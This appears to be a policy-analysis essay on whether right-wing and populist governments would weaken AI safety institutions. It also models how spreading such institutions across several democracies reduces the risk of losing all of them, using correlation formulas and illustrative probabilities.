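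Right-wing governments also need enough power to act. *Windows of opportunity* (Smith and Urpelainen, 2015) found that right-wing governments in 29 industrialized countries between 1978 and 2007 cut product market regulation strongly only when neither the legislature nor the government was fragmented. Sweden's parliament now has eight parties, and four of them share a minority government. The rise of the populist right may make such fragmentation more common, since a new party that takes a fifth of the seats usually makes it harder for any other party to govern alone.

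The newest study casts more doubt on the effect of ideology. Herre (2026), in *Where ideology matters*, classified heads of government around the world since 1945 as left, center or right and found 468 switches between left and right in 121 countries. The model is

Y(t) = γY(t−2) + βX(t−1) + controls + country and year effects + ε

where Y is a policy such as deregulation, X is whether a left-wing head of government was in office a year earlier, and β is the difference between left and right. Worldwide, left-wing governments deregulated less than right-wing ones, but only by about 0.03 standard deviations. Among long-standing OECD members, there was no robust difference, and the estimates leaned slightly towards more deregulation under the left.

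Herre and Potrafke disagree partly because they rely on different measures. Herre's data on regulation end in 2004 and combine finance, trade and agriculture with product markets, while many of the studies in Potrafke's review cover only privatization or a few industries. Even studies of the same industries, such as telecoms and electricity, have reached opposite conclusions about which side liberalized more. Right-wing governments in rich democracies have probably deregulated somewhat more than left-wing ones, but the difference varies too much by period, industry and coalition to predict what a particular government will do.

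Findings about telecoms rules are also weak evidence about AI safety institutions, most of which can't ban or fine anyone. A government that dislikes binding rules could close its institution because it sees it as more bureaucracy, or keep it as a less burdensome substitute for regulation.

### Where the populist right stands on the economy

"Right-wing" is a particularly poor guide to the economic policies of the populist right. Across Western European parties in general, however, those that are conservative on culture usually want freer markets too. In *Ideological Polarization and Far-Right Parties in Europe*, Dalton and Berning used expert ratings of parties in 14 countries from 2006 to 2019 to build one scale from three economic issues (taxes versus social spending, deregulation, and redistribution) and another from five cultural issues, including immigration. In 2019 the two scales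 correlated at 0.73 when larger parties were given more weight.

Far-right parties are the exception. They are very conservative on culture but close to the center on economics, and increasingly so over the period. Some, most prominently National Rally, have moved further left on economics, and others avoid taking a clear position. A centrist economic program lets them attract workers who like their stance on immigration but would not vote for lower taxes and less welfare.

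In *Learning to Drive Backwards*, Mesarovich writes that the populist right in Europe tends to want a larger role for the state, partly to protect national sovereignty, while in Latin America it tends to want freer markets because it is reacting against the protectionism of earlier left-wing governments. Its economic policy depends on whom it regards as the enemy. On AI, hostility to the officials in Brussels who write the rules would favor deregulation, while hostility to the technology companies in California that want fewer rules would favor stricter regulation.

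### Populists in office and expert agencies

Populists may have a different reason to weaken AI safety institutions, namely that experts run them. According to Mesarovich's summary, research by Michael Bauer and colleagues finds that populist-right governments concentrate decisions at the top and reject expertise. They try to close ministries or agencies, undercut committees, restrict public consultation and publicly shame officials who resist. They want a civil service that carries out orders and has no say in policy.

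This describes the American center better than a theory of deregulation. The government has kept the center's technical skills but reduced its independence, for instance by asking officials to report informally to a White House office. But Mesarovich gives no figures on how often populists treat agencies this way, and a president of any party may want more control over a body that tests a strategically important technology.

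Courts, legislatures and coalition partners can limit such behavior. Herre found some evidence that ideology matters more where these checks on the executive are weak, although the effects on deregulation were mostly not statistically significant. If populists weaken the checks, their views on AI will matter more afterwards. A populist-right party that supports a minority government from outside has much less control over a small technical agency than a president whose appointees run the agency's parent department.

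### How deregulation spread without a common swing in votes

In the 1980s and 1990s, governments of very different parties opened their economies at about the same time. Potrafke treats Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher as leaders of an international partisan wave, but the Democrat Jimmy Carter signed the law that deregulated American airlines in 1978, and Labour governments liberalized the economies of Australia and New Zealand in the 1980s.

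Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) explain such patterns by policy diffusion, in which governments' decisions systematically depend on other countries' earlier choices. They distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion.

- Coercion: a powerful country or lender attaches conditions to money, trade or protection.
- Competition: a government loosens its rules because investors could otherwise move to a country that already has.
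- Learning: a government adopts a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere.
- Emulation: a government adopts a policy because respected countries have made it look normal, whether or not it works.

Diffusion between parties, by contrast, concerns their programs and may never affect a law.

Privatization and openness to foreign capital both followed an S-shaped curve. A few governments moved first, many followed quickly, and then the trend leveled off. Simmons and colleagues also concluded that countries became more alike, because the standard deviation of each policy fell relative to its mean. This ratio can mislead, since it also falls when every country liberalizes by the same amount. If the mean rises from 2 to 4 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the ratio halves although the countries are as far apart as before.

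An S-curve doesn't prove that governments copied one another, either, since they may have been responding to a common shock. Jeffry Frieden and Ronald Rogowski argued that cheaper transport and communication made it more costly everywhere to keep an economy closed. Beth Simmons and colleagues accept that such shocks matter but think governments also watch how others respond to them. In a 2004 study of restrictions on trade payments, capital and exchange rates, Simmons and Zachary Elkins had found that governments tended to follow their economic competitors and culturally similar countries.

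Policies can therefore correlate more strongly than elections do. For two countries, let ρ be the correlation between their vote swings, a the correlation in each country between votes and who governs, and b the correlation between who governs and policy. Let d be the correlation between each country's policy and an outside influence that both share, such as competition for investment. If that influence is unrelated to elections and nothing else connects the countries, then

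correlation between policies = a²b²ρ + d²

With invented values of 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.5 for d, and a correlation of 0.1 between the vote swings, elections contribute about 0.002 and the outside influence contributes 0.25. Even if the swings were perfectly correlated, elections would contribute only 0.02. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI policy, but every weak link between votes and policy reduces how much elections can contribute.

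### Can the populist right's policies spread too?

Mesarovich asks which of the four mechanisms could spread the policies of populist-right governments. The essay proposes research and sets out expectations without testing them, but it includes useful cases. Coercion has sometimes worked, as when Trump threatened tariffs to make Colombia accept deportation flights, but it has worked less well against China and India. Learning and emulation can happen through the populist right's own conferences and think tanks, although these governments may judge a policy by whether it wins elections or strengthens their hold on power.

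Governments without populists can also adopt such policies. An Australian approach to asylum seekers, based on deterrence, detention and deportation, later spread to the United States, Britain and Italy. In Britain, the mainstream-right Conservatives tried to send asylum seekers to Rwanda.

Mesarovich expects competition to matter little, because populist-right governments care more about fighting their chosen enemies than about market signals. AI policy fits this view poorly. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and justified looser rules by competition with China. Yet the plan also assigned the American center to evaluate advanced AI systems for national security risks. Competition can thus lead a government to cut regulation and still keep a testing body.

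Populists seem unlikely to copy one another in closing AI safety institutions, since few voters have heard of these bodies. Pressure from Washington is a more plausible way for such policies to spread. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and governments of any party might give in.

### AI policy on the right and left, 2025–2026

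The American right is split over AI rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, supported the ban. Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley and 17 Republican governors opposed it, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. That September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced systems to government testing. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, while Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was promoting new ones.

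These politicians belong to the same party, and several of its best-known populists are among the strongest supporters of regulation. AI policy after a Republican victory therefore depends on which wing of the party the president listens to.

In Britain, a center-left government narrowed the AI Safety Institute's focus, a change people might have expected from the right. Labour renamed the institute in February 2025 and said it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A few days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Labour may have wanted to please Washington, but it can't have copied the American center's new name, which came four months later.

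Positions on EU law are just as hard to predict from party labels. The European Parliament passed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The two groups that then contained most populist-right parties together had more than 120 members, so most of those members can't have voted against it.

Since then, populist-right governments have differed in their approach to AI regulation. Giorgia Meloni's government in Italy proposed the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU, which parliament passed in September 2025. The law punishes spreading harmful deepfakes with up to five years in prison and gives oversight to two agencies that answer to the government. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government allowed the police to use facial recognition against people attending banned Pride marches, a policy that critics said violated the EU's AI Act. Neither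 measure concerned testing advanced AI for dangerous abilities.

Some of the pressure to loosen the EU's AI Act came from the mainstream right. Sweden's centre-right prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called its rules confusing in June 2025 and asked the EU to pause them. That November, the European Commission under Ursula von der Leyen, a Christian Democrat, proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

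### Do party labels predict hostility?

Party labels don't predict which governments create AI safety institutions. The table lists eight national institutions by the date their governments announced them or, in Germany's case, decided to create one.

| Country | Date | Government | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Conservatives | Right |
| United States | November 2023 | Democrats | Left |
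| Japan | December 2023 | Liberal Democrats and Komeito | Right |
| Canada | April 2024 | Liberals | Center-left |
| South Korea | May 2024 | People Power Party | Right |
| France | January 2025 | Centrists and conservatives | Center |
| Australia | November 2025 | Labor | Center-left |
| Germany | June 2026 | Christian Democrats and Social Democrats | Mixed |

Right-wing governments created three of the eight institutions, left or center-left governments created three, and centrist or mixed coalitions created two. All eight appeared in less than three years, which looks more like policy diffusion, or a common reaction to rapid progress in AI, than the work of one party family. Institutions that spread this way could also lose support together, even without a change of government.

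None of the eight governments was populist-right. India's government, which many scholars classify as populist-right, announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, so such governments don't always oppose these institutes. But among the national members of the international network, only the United States currently has a populist-right government overseeing such an institution, which it inherited from its opponents.

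One case is very little evidence of how often populist-right governments turn hostile. If the American center's loss of independence counts as redirection, one out of one has turned hostile, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 100 percent. If it doesn't, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 95 percent. Under a looser definition that included any narrowing of an institution's work, Britain's Labour government would count as hostile too.

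Whether an incoming government is right-wing is probably less useful to a forecaster than how it treats other expert agencies, who will appoint the AI safety institution's head, and whether the government needs the institution's tests for national security. Judged by their treatment of expert agencies, populists are more likely than other conservatives to weaken the institution. A national security need for the tests could protect it under either, though perhaps only for work on cyberattacks and weapons.

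## How much risk does spreading AI safety institutions across democracies remove?

Spreading AI safety institutions over five countries instead of one probably removes most of the risk of losing all of them, but little of the risk of losing most of them. If each government had a 30 percent chance of being hostile, the chance that all five were hostile at once would be between about 0.6 and 5 percent, compared with 0.24 percent if hostility in one country were independent of hostility in the others.

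Every input to these figures is an assumption. The 30 percent is a round number chosen for illustration, because there are too few cases to estimate it. Unless stated otherwise, ρ in this section means the correlation between two governments' hostility, where each government is either hostile or not, and the calculations assume that the institutions are equally large and that ρ is the same for every pair of countries.

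### The effective number of jurisdictions

The effective number of jurisdictions is the number of fully independent countries that would spread risk as well as the actual, correlated ones do. For n equal institutions, it is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With five institutions, the effective number is 5 when ρ is 0, 3.6 when ρ is 0.1, 2.8 when ρ is 0.2, and 1.7 when ρ is 0.5.

The idea comes from research on combining information. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied estimates whose errors are related, as when several forecasters rely on the same data. They showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of additional sources can fall very quickly.

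Each added host country also contributes less than the one before. When ρ is 0.2, a second host raises the effective number of independent hosts from 1 to 1.7, a fifth raises it from 2.5 to 2.8, and a tenth raises it from 3.5 to 3.6. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here, so a network of fifty institutions would spread risk less well than five independent ones.

Spreading AI safety institutions across democracies tends to keep the actual loss closer to the average, but it doesn't lower the average. On average, 30 percent of the institutions have a hostile government, whether there is one host country or fifty. With a single host, the share of institutions lost is always either 0 or 100 percent, so its standard deviation is 46 percentage points. With five hosts, the standard deviation falls to 20 points if the hosts are independent and 27 if they have a correlation of 0.2.

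### The chance that all five governments are hostile

A beta-binomial model can give the probability of the worst case, which the effective number doesn't. It assumes that all countries share a political climate, which sets each government's chance of being hostile. That chance might be 10 percent in a mild climate and 60 percent in a harsh one, with an average of 30 percent over all climates. Within a given climate, each government turns hostile independently of the others. The more the climate varies, the higher the correlation between governments.

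A convenient way to calculate the result is to add one government at a time. If p is the average chance of hostility and the first k governments have all turned out to be hostile, the chance that the next one is hostile too is

(p(1 − ρ) + kρ) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When p is 30 percent and ρ is 0.2, the first government has a 30 percent chance of being hostile. If it is, the climate is probably harsh, so the chance for the second rises to 44 percent. For the third, fourth and fifth, the chance is 53, 60 and 65 percent if all the earlier ones are hostile. Multiplying the five figures gives a 2.7 percent chance that all five governments are hostile.

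| ρ | Effective number | All five hostile | Three or more hostile | None hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.24% | 16% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.2% | 21% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.7% | 24% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 10.6% | 28% | 47% |
| 1 (same as one host) | 1.0 | 30% | 30% | 70% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the worst case is about eleven times as likely as with independent governments, and about one-eleventh as likely as with a single host. Anyone who assumed independence would badly underestimate the danger, but spreading the institutions would still have been a good decision.

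Spreading institutions across countries protects much less against losing a majority of them. The chance of that is 30 percent with one host country and still 24 percent with five, at a correlation of 0.2. Spreading is therefore most useful if one or two surviving institutions could preserve essential knowledge and testing methods until the others recover. If the work needs most of the institutions to cooperate, adding countries helps little, and making each institution harder to close would help more.

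The last column shows that spreading institutions across more countries makes losing at least one of them more likely. A single host keeps its institution 70 percent of the time, while five independent hosts all keep theirs only 17 percent of the time, so a network of many countries will probably lose a member now and then.

The correlation between pairs of countries also doesn't fully determine the probability of the worst case. Suppose that all governments do the same thing in one period out of five, and act independently in the other four. Any two governments then have a correlation of 0.2, as before, but the chance that all five are hostile is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0.24, or 6.2 percent, more than twice the beta-binomial figure. The beta-binomial model suits a political climate that varies gradually, while this one suits rare events that push every government the same way, such as a trade ultimatum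 from Washington that none feels able to refuse.

### When one institution is much larger than the others

Real institutions differ in staff, money and access to AI models. To allow for this, let C be the sum of the squares of each institution's share of total capacity. The effective number becomes

effective number = 1 / (C + (1 − C)ρ)

Suppose one institution holds 60 percent of the capacity and four others hold 10 percent each. C is then 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, compared with 0.20 for five equal institutions. When ρ is 0.2, the effective number is 1/(0.40 + 0.60 × 0.2), or 1.9, compared with 2.8 if the five were equal.

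Even if the five governments were independent, such a lopsided network would have an effective number of only 2.5. In this example, concentrating capacity in one country therefore lowers the effective number more than a correlation of 0.2 does. Concentration also removes the small protection against losing most of the capacity. The large institution's government is hostile 30 percent of the time, whatever the other four governments do, and at least 60 percent of the capacity is then at risk.

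The formula still assumes that capacity in one country can replace capacity in another. That is optimistic if, for example, AI companies give only one institution early access to their models. For work that depends on early access, the effective number of institutions would then be 1, however many exist.

### From correlated votes to hostile governments

Most of the published evidence concerns vote shares, and the correlation between them can't go directly into the formulas above because an election turns a vote share into a win or a loss. A party governs whether it wins by one point or ten, so a local scandal can decide a close race even if the country shared most of its swing with its neighbors.

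A simple model shows how much correlation this costs. Suppose the right's results in two countries follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the right has even odds of winning in each. If the votes have a correlation of r, the correlation between the winners is

(2/π) × arcsin(r)

with the angle in radians. When r is 0.3, this is about 0.19. In other words, the right wins in both countries 30 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if the votes were unrelated. The even odds don't matter much. If the right had a 30 percent chance in each country, the correlation between the winners would be 0.18.

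Coalition bargaining can weaken the link further, as it did in Sweden in 2026. The link can also weaken after a right-wing party wins office, because the party may not act against an AI safety institution. Suppose that 60 percent of right-wing governments turn hostile and no others do, which brings the overall chance of hostility back to 30 percent. If each right-wing government decides independently, a correlation of 0.3 between countries' votes produces a correlation of only 0.08 in hostility.

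Policies can spread across governments without any common swing in votes, because governments may face the same lobbying, the same American tariff threats or the same competition for investment. *Closure* (2015), a chapter of Caramani's *The Europeanization of Politics*, describes two historical cases in which outside events limited the choices of many governments at once. The end of communist rule in Eastern Europe made left-wing politics less radical and narrowed the options in economic policy, and European integration limited what national governments could do. According to the chapter, such changes affected the programs of cabinets most, because small protest parties in opposition never have to put their platforms into practice.

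The last column of the next table includes such pressure as an assumed correlation of 0.5 between right-wing governments' decisions to turn hostile.

| Correlation in votes | In who wins | In hostility, separate decisions | In hostility, shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

With these invented inputs, shared pressure matters more than votes. Adding shared pressure to unrelated elections produces as much correlation in hostility as raising the correlation in votes from 0 to 0.5. A forecaster with limited time might therefore learn more from studying how governments respond to Washington and AI companies than from studying electoral waves.

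The table also leaves out left-wing and centrist governments that turn hostile. If they respond to the same pressure, party labels matter even less, and hostility could be more correlated than the last column shows.

### A plausible range for ρ

A reasonable range for ρ is 0.05 to 0.3, with 0.15 as a working figure. No study has estimated ρ directly, so the range is based on evidence about votes and heads of government and on guesses about policy.

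The evidence suggests that the correlation in votes across countries is low. Wallach's data imply a correlation of about 0.1, and the estimated effect of banking crises implies one of 0.05 to 0.17 in populist-right swings. Other shared shocks would raise the correlation, as would anger at governments while the populist right is in opposition, so 0.1 to 0.3 seems plausible. According to the table, the correlation in hostility would then be 0.03 to 0.08 if governments decide separately, and 0.18 to 0.25 if they face strong shared pressure.

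Data on who governed offer a partial check. Brambor and Lindvall (2018), in *The Ideology of Heads of Government, 1870-2012*, classified the leaders of 33 countries in Western Europe, the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region as left, center or right. Since the 1950s, the right's share of democratic governments has hovered around 40 percent. With 25 democracies, that share would typically differ from its average by about 10 percentage points if the governments were unrelated, 18 points if they had a correlation of 0.1, and 28 points if the correlation were 0.3. In the last case, the right would fairly often hold fewer than one government in eight or more than two in three. The share has been steadier than that, which suggests a correlation below 0.3.

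This check is rough. Brambor and Lindvall don't estimate a correlation, and they describe shorter fluctuations around the long-run level, possibly caused by coordinated business cycles. Some countries, Japan above all, have also had right-wing governments for most of the period, which would keep the overall share steady even if the others moved together.

Their data also show much slower movements. The left expanded its hold on government from the mid-1930s to the early 1950s, then lost ground in the two decades that people often remember as the golden age of social democracy. These movements matter for an institution that should last for decades, because two governments elected in different years may be largely unrelated in the short run and still belong to the same long wave.

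Correlations estimated in one period may also fail to hold in another. Jiao and colleagues found that American counties moved together strongly in presidential elections between 2020 and 2024, but much less in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when local politics and local economies still softened the effect of national shocks. These counties are in one country, where voters choose between the same two candidates, so the size of their correlation is no evidence of how closely Germany and Japan move together. The change over time is still a reason not to treat ρ as a constant. Correlations can also rise in a crisis, which is when a backup is most needed.

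Some pairs of countries may even have a negative correlation. This could happen if voters rally against American threats, as perhaps in Canada, or if voters in both countries turn against incumbents who are on opposite sides. The polarization that Böhmelt and colleagues describe would also weaken any common swing. These effects are a reason to expect an average correlation below 0.3, but they would have to be very common to bring the average across a whole network below zero.

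At the low end of the correlation range, five equal institutions are equivalent to 4.2 independent ones, and the chance that all five governments are hostile is 0.6 percent. At the high end, they are equivalent to 2.3, and the chance is 4.9 percent. The working correlation of 0.15 gives 3.1 independent institutions and a 1.9 percent chance.

The basis for this range is very weak. It combines a small sample of elections from sixty years ago, arithmetic about banking crises, a share of governments that leaves out most of the detail, and an invented figure for policy pressure. Anyone who thinks a hostile American administration could force most of its allies to follow has good reason to use 0.5 or more.

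The chance that a single government is hostile is an even bigger source of uncertainty than ρ. If ρ is 0.2, lowering that chance from 30 percent to 10 percent means all five governments are hostile 0.3 percent of the time, while raising it to 50 percent means they all are 10.7 percent of the time. Making each institution harder to close or redirect, for example through a legal mandate or a national security role, could therefore reduce the danger more than choosing countries carefully would.

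### Choosing host countries that differ

Some pairs of countries are more correlated than others, so the choice of the next host matters. Suppose four institutions of equal size already exist in countries whose governments have a correlation of 0.3 with one another. Their effective number is 2.1, and all four governments are hostile at the same time 6.6 percent of the time. The table shows what a fifth institution of the same size adds.

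| Fifth host | Effective number | All hosts hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 6.6% |
| Correlation of 0.3 with the others | 2.3 | 4.9% |
| Unrelated to the others | 2.9 | 2.0% |

The unrelated country adds nearly five times as much to the effective number as the similar one. Even an unrelated host with a 50 percent chance of a hostile government would reduce the chance of total loss to 3.3 percent, which is lower than with a similar host that has a 30 percent chance of a hostile government. However, the institution in the unrelated country would face a hostile government half the time.

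Without reliable estimates of ρ for particular pairs, we have to look for visible differences that should lower it. Election calendars are the easiest to check. Suppose four hosts have four-year terms, and a one-year wave turns every government elected during it hostile. If all four vote in the same year, the wave has a one in four chance of turning them all hostile. If one votes each year, the wave turns exactly one hostile. The average loss is one institution in both cases, but all four can be lost only if the elections fall in the same year.

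Staggered elections help only against waves shorter than an electoral term. If a wave lasts four years, all four hosts will vote during it whether or not their elections are staggered. The luxury-party vote in Kayser's polls followed the business cycle, and anger about prices can also fade within a few years, so staggering should offer some protection against both, but almost none against the long-run rise of the populist right.

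*Simultaneous elections in a polarized society make single-party sweeps more likely* (2025) finds a related effect within countries, with American and Indian elections as its main examples. In a polarized society few voters are undecided, so the result depends mostly on which party's supporters turn out. When several contests share a ballot, the same turnout affects them all and one party is more likely to win everything. This mechanism doesn't apply across countries, because they don't share a turnout. India's parliaments have five-year terms but hold early elections when a government falls, so election dates that are staggered across countries today may not stay staggered.

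National elections are not well staggered at present. Britain, the United States, Germany, Canada and Australia all held one between July 2024 and May 2025. Germany, Britain and Canada will all vote again in 2029 unless one of them votes early. France elects a president in 2027 and South Korea in 2030, so on timing alone either would be a better backup for those three.

A second visible difference is which side governs. Britain, Canada and Australia all have center-left governments. If voters turned against incumbents, all three could move to the right, and two of them vote in the same year. They are also culturally close, so they are probably worse backups for one another than three hosts picked at random from the network.

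Governing parties change too often to base a permanent choice of location on which countries currently have opposite governments. That difference could guide shorter-term decisions, such as which partner keeps copies of test results and software for the next few years. Opposite governments also protect less against the populist right where it has never held office.

Exposure to shocks lasts longer. Countries that export to the same customers or use the same currency are likely to have slumps and price rises at the same time. Fortunato and colleagues found that the economic and political ties associated with more similar electorates are also associated with more similar exposure to the surge in Chinese imports.

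Their comparison of where voters place themselves between left and right shows roughly which European electorates resemble one another. Belgium and Switzerland are the most similar pair on average, and Latvia and Spain the least. Nine of the ten least similar pairs combine a Western European country with a formerly communist one. The lasting features of each pair account for 85 percent of the variation that their model explains, so these resemblances should be fairly stable, though they can change. Between 2004 and 2007, for example, Germany and Portugal became less alike in what they produced and traded relatively less with each other, and the similarity of their voters fell by about 20 percent.

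Countries with similar views don't necessarily swing together, so this map is only indirect evidence about ρ. It is still a reason to consider Central and Eastern Europe, where no country is itself a member of the international network. A host there might have political swings less correlated with those of existing hosts, but it might also be more likely to have a hostile government, given the potential support that Danieli and colleagues' model predicts for the populist right.

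An unusual host also needs an institution large enough to take over substantial work. In the example with four existing institutions, adding an unrelated fifth host raised the effective number from 2.1 to 2.9 because its institution was as large as the others. If it held only 2 percent of total capacity, the effective number would rise only to 2.2.
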